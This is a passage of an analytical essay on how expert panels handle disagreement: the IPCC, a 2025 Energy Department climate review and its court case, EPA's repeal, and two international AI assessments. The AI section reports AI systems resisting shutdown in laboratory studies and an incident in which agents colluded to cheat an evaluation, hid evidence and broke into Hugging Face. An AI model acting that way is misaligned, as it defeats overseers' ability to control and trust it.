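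The IPCC took fourteen years to move in that direction. In 2021 it gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions are very high. Separately, drawing partly on an expert elicitation, it warned that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets. One consensus report can therefore include both an agreed range and a worse possibility on which there is no agreement.

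An agreed number can also be hard to change. In 1998, Jeroen van der Sluijs and his co-authors, whom Hulme cites, described how the policy debate had become anchored to the estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC still gave that range in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021. A stable figure helps negotiators, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether each new panel arrived at the old range afresh or saw too little reason to depart from it.

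### The 2010 review

The fourth assessment's volume on the effects of warming also wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim taken from a campaign group's report. Reviewers queried the passage before publication, but the authors left it in. After the error became public in early 2010, the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures.

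The council's committee judged the assessment process successful overall, but it wanted review editors to make sure that authors dealt properly with reviewers' comments and reflected real controversies. It also criticised authors for attaching high confidence to statements that were vague or poorly supported. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, a procedure for correcting errors and stricter rules on sources that had not been peer reviewed. It limited its chair to one term and gave all three working groups the same guidance on calibrated language. It also set up the recommended executive committee, but filled it with its own office-holders and left out the outsiders the council had wanted to include.

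These were sensible repairs to a system that had let a bad sentence through. They did less about the problem Oppenheimer and his co-authors had raised, since a panel can answer every comment carefully and still leave an unresolved dispute out of its headline range. The episode also showed a limit of open review. Reviewers had noticed the bad sentence in time, but its authors decided what to do about the reviewers' comments.

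### How much of the literature the authors can read

The IPCC's rules require a comprehensive assessment, which is getting harder to deliver. According to earlier research reported in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025), the number of studies cited in the IPCC's first assessment was equal to 60% of the number of climate studies in Web of Science, a large index of academic journals. By the sixth assessment, it was about 15%.

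One explanation is that the authors have become more selective and pass over weaker or repetitive work. The other is that they can't keep up and may be missing important work. Al Khourdajie allows for some of the first but considers the second a serious risk. The ratio alone is not enough to tell the two apart. If the literature grew a hundredfold while the ratio fell from 60% to 15%, the authors would still be citing twenty-five times as many papers. They also read papers that they do not cite. A better test would be to ask specialists whether any of a random sample of uncited studies would have changed a finding.

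The reports have grown anyway. Two of the three main volumes of the sixth assessment run to more than 2,000 pages, and the other to more than 3,000. Al Khourdajie suggests using machine learning to find and sort studies, while leaving experts to judge their quality, because the tools cannot yet assess a study's methods or weigh conflicting results. That would help with the searching, but volunteers with limited time would still have to read the studies it finds.

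### Five authors and an energy secretary

The Department of Energy's review was meant to bear on a single American decision, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) endangerment finding on greenhouse gases. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA must regulate a pollutant from new vehicles once it makes such a finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* divides the finding into two judgements, that the pollutant may reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare and that the vehicles' emissions contribute to the pollution. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases counted as pollutants under the Act and told EPA to decide whether they were dangerous. In 2009 EPA found that they were, and it based its later limits on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks on that finding.

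EPA began to reconsider the finding in early 2025. In March, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, the Department of Energy formed a Climate Working Group, which sent its report to EPA in May. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, personally invited the members: the climate scientists John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. All had published on climate and were well known for doubting that warming was as dangerous as most of their colleagues believed. That spring the White House also dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment, the government's regular climate review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026).

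The department published the group's report in July 2025, and EPA cited it when proposing to rescind the finding. The five authors argued that carbon dioxide brought benefits as well as risks, that climate models were biased and that much research relied on extreme scenarios. They concluded that policymakers should weigh the risks of warming against the cost of acting and the need for affordable energy. They wrote that they had agreed to the work on condition that no government official had editorial oversight, and that the department had kept to this.

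On 2 September, more than 85 climate scientists, led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, published a rebuttal of over 400 pages, accusing the working group of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting studies. Two weeks later, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the federal government, released their own assessment. It re-examined the question EPA had answered in 2009 rather than reviewing the working group's report. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* reports that the Academies found the evidence linking emissions to public harm had become stronger since 2009.

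Dessler, Kopp and their co-authors selected themselves, so their rebuttal was no more neutral than the report it attacked, though readers could check its claims against the studies. The Academies' assessment carries more weight as a judgement because they picked a committee to answer the question rather than to argue for a side. The committee finished in under two months, which suggests that a consensus assessment need not take as long as the IPCC's. But its job was easier because it could start from a narrow question and decades of earlier assessments.

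### The lawsuit

In August 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, two advocacy organisations, sued the department, EPA and the working group. They relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires committees advising the federal government to have a fair balance of members, hold open meetings and make their records public. They alleged that Wright had quietly picked five sceptics to help justify a decision the administration had already made.

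The government argued that the law did not apply, because the group had met only to exchange facts and information with officials. Young, the federal judge in the case, rejected this in *Order* (2025). He found that one round of comments from officials on a draft was not the kind of exchange the law exempts. He also found that the group's conclusion was plainly advice, because it recommended a different approach to climate policy. But he refused to order the immediate release of the group's records. The plaintiffs had already sent EPA their comments on the report, and they could challenge any final decision that relied on it.

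The department had meanwhile dissolved the group. It then argued that the claims no longer mattered because the group no longer existed, according to the Ars Technica article *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working group was illegal*. By December, the Justice Department had stopped contesting the claim that officials had broken the transparency law, and Young ordered them to hand over the records, E&E News reported in *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. In January he made them name the federal employees who had reviewed the draft.

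On 30 January 2026 Young entered judgment that the group had been subject to the Act. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he was satisfied that disclosure had repaired the harm to the plaintiffs, and he dismissed EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Department of Energy had broken the Act. He did not rule on the group's science, since the Act concerns how officials take advice, not the quality of the advice. The remedy also came too late for the public debate it was supposed to protect, because EPA's comment period had closed in September, months before anyone outside the government saw the records.

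### EPA repeals the finding without the report

EPA rescinded the endangerment finding on 12 February 2026. In a footnote to the final rule, EPA (2026) stated that it was not relying on the working group's May 2025 draft or July 2025 report for any part of the decision, citing as one reason the concerns commenters had raised about the draft. It also dropped its proposal to make a new scientific finding, but added that the EPA administrator still had doubts about the science behind the endangerment finding.

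EPA's main arguments were now legal. It claimed that this part of the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and that Congress has to decide a question as big as climate policy. It also argued that limits on vehicle emissions were futile. It estimated that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make the world only about 0.037°C cooler and the sea about 1.4 centimetres lower in 2100 than they would otherwise be.

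Those estimates came from climate models, which EPA assumed were valid for the purpose. EPA relied on them even though the working group, whose report was supposed to help the agency, had warned against relying on flawed models. RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, drew attention to this modelling in *EPA’s final ruling on CO2* (2026) and welcomed the fact that EPA had not disputed the danger of greenhouse gases.

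EPA's futility argument is partly a scientific estimate and partly a judgement about responsibility. In 2009 the agency calculated that American vehicles produced about 4.3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and decided that even small contributors had to do their part. In 2026 it decided that such a contribution was too small to justify the cost. More climate evidence would not settle the disagreement, because the two administrations differ over what a country owes when its share of a global problem is small.

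States, cities and environmental groups have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. In a July 2026 motion, they complained that EPA had based its futility argument on the working group's draft in the proposed rule, then replaced that draft in the final rule with an analysis whose methods and data it had not disclosed beforehand. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, Menton (2026), a blogger who supports the repeal, quotes the motion at length and calls its grounds trivial. They seem more serious, since the public had no chance to test the numbers EPA finally used. But the court has not decided whether the change was unlawful.

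The repeal took effect in April. In August, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on the sceptical blog Watts Up With That?, complained that the court had still not set a timetable for the main arguments. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that on 5 October the judges rejected a request from a group of young plaintiffs to suspend the repeal.

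### Whether the challenge was a fair one

Hulme collects arguments for organised challenge from people with no wish to defend fossil fuels, so the case for it does not depend on Wright's motives. When a panel's authority depends on unanimity, its members are under pressure to agree too early. A published minority view can make the majority's more credible, because readers can see that the dissenters were heard. Courts and parliaments make binding decisions without unanimous support.

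Some experimental evidence suggests that one team's answer can mislead. In a 2018 study that Hulme cites, Raphael Silberzahn and his colleagues gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. A policymaker who had hired only one team would not have known that the answer depended on the choice of analysts. This supports the complaint that a single expert report can look more certain than it is, though it is a better argument for using several assessors than for appointing a team of sceptics.

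The IPCC's publicity makes it more vulnerable to critics by tying its authority to agreement among scientists. Five qualified scientists who disagree then seem to undermine that authority. Hulme notes that many of the IPCC's critics also assume its authority depends on agreement. A panel that regularly published minority statements would give outsiders less reason to think that a dissenting report had revealed something hidden.

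In a 2017 article in *The Wall Street Journal*, Koonin had already proposed a way to organise such a challenge. A "red team" of scientists would criticise a major climate report and a "blue team" would answer. The two would exchange documents until they had nothing new to add. A commission would oversee the process and hold public hearings to establish where the teams agreed and disagreed.

The 2025 exercise had only the red team. That makes the group's one-sided membership easier to defend than its critics allow, because nobody expects a red team to be balanced. But it also means that someone else had to provide the opposing response. Defenders could point to the case already made at length by the IPCC and the earlier National Climate Assessments, though those documents came too early to respond to what the group wrote. The scientists who did respond had to organise themselves, and the department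 then dissolved the group, which left no official panel to answer them.

The process also lacked an impartial judge. Wright chose the critics, and the decision belonged to EPA, which was part of the same administration and was already reconsidering the finding. An advocate's report can still be useful to a reader who is open to either conclusion, but it is hard to believe that EPA was open to both.

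The secrecy also made the group's claim of independence hard to assess. The group insisted that officials had no editorial control, but Down To Earth's *Trump’s plan to wipe out US climate rules* (2026) describes emails from the court case that suggest political appointees tried to direct the review. Both accounts could be true, because officials can steer a report by setting its brief and choosing its authors, without editing it. Open meetings and prompt publication of the records would have let readers judge the claim before the decision was made.

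The department got some things right. The authors had relevant expertise and signed their work, and the public could comment on it. Five people could not match the coverage of the IPCC's hundreds, but critics can do their job by finding one important mistake.

They may have had some good points. The IPCC itself recognised in 2021 that some of the newest climate models warmed too fast, so it adjusted its temperature projections. It also noted that the highest-emission scenarios had come to look unlikely. A commission like the one Koonin proposed could have separated the criticisms that many climate scientists accept from those that don't hold up against the data. EPA dropped the report and decided on other grounds, so no official body has had to do this, and both sides can keep claiming that they won.

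## The two international AI assessments

Since 2024, two groups of experts have tried to do for AI roughly what the IPCC does for climate change. The British government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after hosting an AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report that July. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

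Neither group needs government delegates to approve its text line by line, as IPCC authors do. This lets them work faster, but the experts have to settle among themselves who controls the wording. The chair controls it on the Safety Report. Forty people share that responsibility on the UN panel, and they have not published a method for resolving their disagreements.

### Who chooses the authors

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the Safety Report's first edition. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. Governments take part through a separate advisory panel, to which the UN and each country at the Bletchley summit could nominate a member. This panel meets at least twice during drafting and comments on the text, but doesn't write any of it. The UK government intended to review the rules before later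 editions.

The UN began with an open call, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The secretary-general recommended forty of them, seeking expertise and a balance of sexes, regions, and richer and poorer countries. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with no more than two from any country. The forty then elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

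The UN's selection method gives its panel a better claim to represent the world. The Safety Report probably has more expertise, because its chair can appoint anyone he likes and so can find a specialist for each chapter, while the UN panel's forty members, chosen partly for balance, have to cover everything from crop forecasting to cyberattacks.

Governments argued about how much influence they should have over the UN panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted a bigger role in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies.

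The US government has distanced itself from both assessments. It supported the Safety Report's 2025 edition but not the 2026 one. The resolution creating the UN panel passed by consensus in August 2025, but in February 2026, before the panel had made any findings, the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing its members, arguing that the UN was overstepping its role. One of the main benefits of a consensus assessment is that governments find it hard to dismiss later, but the UN panel starts without the support of the country where most of the leading developers are based.

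### Who decides what the reports say

Under the UK government's rules, the chair has the final decision on the Safety Report's scope, its writers and its content, including the wording. He and the secretariat first try to get the advisory panel to agree. Advisers who still disagree with the near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The rules give this right to the advisers, who are mostly government nominees, but not to the writers. A specialist who drafted a chapter and lost an argument over it has no formal way to tell readers. The chair's power also makes the report harder to interpret. He can keep a clear sentence that a committee would have made vague, but readers cannot tell whether it reflects the view of a hundred specialists or mainly his own.

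In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) stated that it had full discretion over the content. According to its FAQ, the UN does not review or approve its findings. The panel described the report as "a broad consensus among its members", though members need not endorse every point. The members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

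A policymaker can learn very little from this disclaimer. It would be accurate whether each member objected to a different minor sentence or fifteen members rejected the same major finding. The panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreements, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that it obscured the disagreements. The five researchers, from the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, want the panel to publish what it counts as consensus, how it handles minority positions, and summaries of its meetings.

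Their complaint is fair about disagreements among the forty members, which the report never identifies, but less fair about disagreements in the wider field. On the economy, for example, the panel reported forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. It also cited a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, who disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI rather than how fast AI would advance. That finding is useful to a finance ministry because it identifies a question whose answer would probably narrow the disagreement.

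The UN panel had to start writing reports without rules of procedure. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles during the negotiations and settled for a vague resolution that did not say how the panel would get such rules. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have an assembly of governments that sets them.

### Which evidence the authors admit

The Safety Report's rules allow sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for review. Authors should use only high-quality sources and acknowledge their limitations. The UN panel also accepts sources without peer review. Its several hundred references include preprints, a consultancy's survey and technical reports from AI companies, as well as journal articles.

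Tucker and colleagues object that the panel relies on evidence it has called unreliable. The panel warned that developers largely design the tests of their own models and choose most of the data that government experts see. Yet Tucker and colleagues argue that the panel's claims about AI's capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, including benchmark scores and an estimate of how fast the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling.

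They overstate this a little. The doubling estimate comes from METR, and many of the benchmark scores come from Epoch AI, a research institute. Neither builds frontier models. But the panel's account of AI-assisted hacking does depend on the developer. For its claims about Mythos Preview, the panel cited Anthropic's announcement and an article by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had used the model to find bugs. An assessor may have no better source when only a few organisations have access to a model, but the panel could still have marked which figures came from a company describing its own product.

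Speed caused problems too. The panel had about four months between its first meeting and publication, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. It reported a 1,000% surge in the monthly number of security bugs fixed in Firefox, from 20 or 30 to 423, which is a rise of between 1,300% and 2,000%. Its summary states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the body of the report gives a figure of roughly 60%, for the United States only, and compares 2018 with 1940. These slips don't affect any major conclusion, but they suggest that nobody had time to check the report closely.

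### Interests and money

The Safety Report's rules call for transparency about the interests of everyone who contributes. They don't specify what contributors must declare, who reviews the declarations or when someone should stand aside. The UN panel's members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. But Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations when the preliminary report came out.

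Such declarations would matter because four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. One of them, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. Such people are worth including because they know things about current systems that few academics can find out. But readers should be able to see whether a member who helped draft a passage on safety testing works for a company that does the testing.

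A chair can have an interest that isn't commercial. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer kinds of AI, and he has argued publicly for years that AI could cause a catastrophe. This does not make him wrong, and a chair with no views on the subject would probably know too little to do the job. But his reputation and his organisation are tied to one side of a disputed question. A sceptic who had built a career on denying the danger would have a similar interest in the other side.

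The UN panel's funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues note that the panel named its funders without disclosing the amounts or conditions, but stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. In late September, Ahmed (2026) went further in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleging close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties would not show that money changed a finding, but the allegation would have done less damage if the panel had already published its members' interests.

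Other scientific bodies offer several models for handling conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues favour full publication and a committee that can make members stand aside. They also want governments to pool their contributions, so that no country's money pays for a particular report.

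They are also uneasy about the secretariat, which sits in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, a body with its own policy aims. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted that office to run it. The panel's FAQ describes a compromise in which the office coordinates the secretariat, which includes staff from two other UN agencies, but does not direct the scientific work. This addresses the worry about formal control, but the people who organise meetings and prepare papers can still influence what a panel of busy volunteers discusses.

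### How each treats loss of control

Experts disagree more about loss of control than about risks such as fraud. In the 2025 Safety Report, Bengio and his co-authors used the term for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They reported broad agreement that the systems of the time were not capable enough to cause this. Some experts considered it implausible in the future and some likely, while others thought the probability modest but the consequences serious enough to deserve attention.

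The 2026 edition still judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, though it noted improvement in relevant areas such as working autonomously. It again reported that experts disagreed widely about the likelihood.

A minister who reads this learns that the question is open, which is valuable. But the minister can't tell whether "some experts" means 5% of them or 50%, or which observation would change either side's mind.

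The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote more bluntly in its preliminary report that the risk of losing control grows significantly as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this risk. It cited laboratory studies in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and systems' growing ability to recognise when they are being tested. It noted that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress and make control harder.

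The panel did not describe how much experts disagree about the likelihood of such a loss of control. Its examples of questions on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions included productivity, jobs and the use of AI to make biological weapons, but not loss of control. Someone who read only that report could easily think that scientists had settled the matter. The panel explained well why economists disagree, and it could have done the same for the risk its co-chair is best known for warning about.

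The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to the subject in September with a short report on the Hugging Face incident, *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. According to its web page, the brief draws on statements by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and wider research. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, and it makes no recommendations.

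The brief's argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of failure, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and making it more competent usually helps. But if a capable system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, greater competence makes the problem worse. The panel put the incident in the second category because the agents worked together to cheat on an evaluation and tried to hide the evidence.

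The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered two lessons in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its press release for the brief. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel added that stopping this incident does not guarantee that humans can keep control of more capable agents, and that uncertainty about the danger is not evidence of safety.

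This treatment is more careful than July's because the panel separated what had happened from what might follow. Both lessons fit the facts, but they call for different policies. If poor security was the main problem, better isolation and monitoring would help a lot, but if training was, they might only delay the next incident. The incident shows that a dangerous combination of motive, ability and opportunity can occur outside a laboratory. It does not show how the same behaviour would develop in stronger systems, and the panel was right not to give a numerical estimate.

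The brief and the Safety Report also define loss of control differently. By the panel's definition, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system once they can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut it down. Someone could reasonably say that OpenAI briefly lost control of its agents in the summer by that definition, but not by the Safety Report's, because OpenAI was able to stop them. Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether loss of control has already happened, and a policymaker who noticed only their answers would think the science was in dispute.

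The panel's members do not all talk about the danger in the same way. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, Barral said at the brief's launch that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa criticised a debate in which the risk is either the end of everything or nothing much. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and acknowledged that experts still disagree about the latter. These remarks are a better guide to the state of opinion than the July report, and it would have helped if the report had included something like them.

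The brief appeared as an advance, unedited version while world leaders were gathering in New York. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that on the same day 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. They probably didn't base it on a document published that day. Oweke notes that the panel's briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, which is a reasonable trade-off for speed as long as governments remember it. The next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

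### Whether the two assessments are independent

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reached conclusions similar to the Safety Report's, but its warnings are not fully independent confirmation. Although the panel is a separate body with a different membership, the same person leads or co-leads both assessments, and the UN nominated a member of the Safety Report's advisory panel. The UN panel also cites the 2026 Safety Report for the evidence dilemma, for the claim that assurances of safety depend largely on developers' goodwill, and for the judgement that existing governance tools are insufficient. Both assessments use METR's measurements.

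If METR's tasks exaggerate what agents can do in real work, both assessments will exaggerate it. Suppose the correlation between their errors is 0.8, which is a guess. By Clemen and Winkler's reasoning, the two would then provide about as much information as 1.1 independent assessments.

The second assessment, by the UN panel, is still useful. It covers subjects that the Safety Report treats briefly or not at all, including farming, how well AI works in less widely spoken languages, and children's rights. Thirty-nine people besides Bengio signed it, many from countries that had little part in the Safety Report. Their governments may therefore be more willing to accept the panel's conclusions, though their acceptance would not be further evidence that the conclusions are true.

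Bengio's double role has practical advantages, since he knows the literature and can keep the two groups from duplicating summaries. But if governments want the UN panel to check the Safety Report, someone else should lead one of the two. The panel could also commission evidence that the Safety Report has not used, such as tests in languages other than English.

### Disputes over emphasis and definitions

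Tucker and colleagues ask why the panel emphasised frontier AI and catastrophe over the harms that existing systems do. They suspect the priorities reflect the research interests of the panel's best-known members. The preliminary report only partly supports their criticism. Loss of control takes up a few paragraphs, while whole sections cover inequality between countries, disinformation, human rights and children.

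The criticism fits the panel's publicity better. The central warning on the panel's web page is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Far more people will see those statements than will read the sections on farming. The critics want the panel to publish an explanation of how it chose and ranked its topics, which would be useful whichever ranking the panel defended.

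They also argue that the panel may push governments towards reckless intervention by calling existing rules inadequate for frontier models. They cite an American export-control order of June 2026 that made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. The order came before the report, so the report cannot have caused it. The general argument still has some merit, because an official who believes that no existing law works has less reason to use the ones that do, but a scientific panel should say the rules are inadequate if they are.

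*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises the UN panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD removed both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act brought back "designed to operate" the following year. The UN panel left out both design and objectives, and described AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio thinks this makes it harder to see that people build these systems and are responsible for them, and that the law will come to overlook this too.

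The comparison is revealing, but the panel did discuss the developers' role. It wrote that a few private firms make many of the decisions about training data and safeguards, and that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm to the information system. Salvaggio himself quotes a version of the second statement. Requiring human-defined objectives could also leave a gap in the law. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing something their developers had not assigned, and a law that covered only objectives chosen by humans might miss them. Restoring the word "designed" would meet most of Salvaggio's concern without creating that gap.

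The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has raised the problem of groupthink, which differs from the smoothing that worries the Umeå researchers. Publishing dissent would help if a panel's members still disagree but their report smooths over the differences. It would not help if the members have talked each other into the same view, and the remedy then is to appoint different people or ask another body. The public remarks of Barral and Bengio suggest that the UN panel has at least some differences to publish. But its rules on balance concern sex, region and nationality, and forty people from nearly as many countries can still share most of their assumptions about AI.

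### Footnotes, votes and a conference

A proposal from researchers at Oxford would make disagreement visible by deciding contested findings with a two-thirds vote and letting dissenting members add footnotes. On a panel of forty, a finding would need 27 votes to be included, and up to 13 dissenting members could explain their objections in footnotes.

Any group that issues a report needs a way to decide what goes into it. A vote can get a scientific question wrong, but the alternatives have problems too. If a panel must reach consensus, a few determined members can weaken a sentence until it means little. If the chair decides, the result depends on one person. A two-thirds rule prevents a small minority from blocking a finding and lets it explain its dissent. The panel would also need to publish the count, because a finding that passes 39 to 1 deserves more confidence than one that passes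 27 to 13.

The proposal depends on members using their right to dissent. Hardly anyone files a minority report at the IPCC, and a member of a UN panel might hesitate to contradict a famous co-chair in print. A government might also press a member from its country to object to an inconvenient finding. Requiring every dissenting footnote to identify the evidence behind the objection would let readers see when that evidence was weak, though it would not stop governments from applying pressure.

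Rishi Bommasani, an AI policy researcher at Stanford, has proposed involving far more scientists. He argues that existing bodies are starting to summarise the evidence on AI but nobody is organising agreement about it, and that NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, should lead that effort. He is right to distinguish the two, because the Safety Report shows what its authors concluded from the literature but not how much of the profession agrees.

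A conference could fill some of the gaps in the treatment of loss of control. It could put the same carefully worded statements to thousands of researchers, publish the share who accept each one, and ask the rest what evidence would change their minds. Assessments could then give a figure instead of referring to "some experts". The conference could repeat the exercise every year, which is often enough to keep up with the field.

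But NeurIPS attendees are mostly specialists in machine learning, and their opinions on how AI will affect wages or biological weapons may be worth little more than other educated people's. Many also work for AI companies or hope to. A survey would therefore need to report answers by employer and by field. It would show how widely researchers hold a belief, but policymakers would still have to ask whether they hold it for good reasons.

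### A panel that can raise an alarm

The EU has given its experts a narrower task. Under its AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of up to 60 experts to advise the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The experts must be independent of AI developers and publicly declare their interests, which goes beyond what the UN panel has done.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the stricter rules for models with systemic risk. The alert has to set out the facts and the reasons for suspicion. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the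 risk, and can restrict or withdraw the model.

Suspicion is a much lower standard of evidence than scientific consensus, but an alert only starts an inquiry, which is likely to cost far less than the harm it might help prevent. Two experts can therefore sign the same alert even if they disagree widely about how likely that harm is.

The arrangement also makes it easier to get information from companies. The UN panel can only ask a company for information, but the EU's experts can ask the Commission to use its legal power to request it, if they can show why they need it. They still have to notice something suspicious first, often from published material. The Commission also doesn't have to act on an alert, so it could ignore one that reflects badly on a powerful company or comes at an awkward moment in trade talks.

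## The science court and the aspartame inquiry

Koonin's plan for red and blue teams resembled an idea fifty years older. In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", in which scientists who disagreed about the facts behind a public decision would argue before other scientists. A journalist nicknamed it the science court. Kantrowitz never liked the name, and his colleague Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, thinks the name harmed the idea by making people imagine an authority that could decree what was true.

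The US government never fully tested the science court, as its supporters wanted. It came closest with a 1980 inquiry into the sweetener aspartame, but the head of the Food and Drug Administration overruled the scientists who served as judges.

### How the court would work

Mazur, a sociologist, had made a similar proposal in 1973 after comparing the disputes over nuclear power and water fluoridation. In both, the experts did not address each other's arguments, and their rhetoric hid what they disagreed about. A few years later one advertisement in *The New York Times* listed hundreds of scientists who opposed nuclear power, and another listed hundreds who supported it. An official could not learn from either list which claims were true.

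In 1976 a task force of presidential advisers, including Kantrowitz and Mazur, published a plan for testing the court. Field (2000), in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*, quotes its main provisions. The organisers would begin by turning a public controversy into questions of fact. In Mazur's example of nuclear power, scientists could judge whether a given amount of radiation might cause a certain number of cancers, but they had no special qualification to decide how many cancers society should accept in return for electricity.

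Each side would have a lead advocate, called a case manager, who would list the factual claims the side's case depended on. The other case manager would accept or challenge each claim, and the accepted ones would go straight into the court's report. Mazur considers this procedure the task force's most important addition, because the list of agreed facts would be useful even if no hearing followed.

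A panel of scientists would then hear the challenged claims in public. The judges would be established experts in neighbouring fields, and the task force ruled out anyone who was biased or did research on the disputed question. In a dispute about radiation and cancer, for instance, a biochemist might qualify but a radiation biologist would not. A referee, probably a scientist advised by a lawyer, would keep order. The case managers could cross-examine each other's positions but could not argue about policy.

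Finally, the judges would publish a report that listed the agreed facts, ruled on the disputed claims and perhaps suggested research on unsettled questions, but did not recommend a policy. Martin (1977), in *Proposed "Science Court"*, adds that any finding would stand only until new evidence arrived. The task force had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth", and hoped only for a defensible technical basis for urgent decisions.

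The idea was briefly popular. About 250 people attended a meeting on it in Leesburg, Virginia, in the autumn of 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, who came as the court's most famous critic, ended up endorsing a trial run. By January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed one too. Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president that month, and his administration had other priorities.

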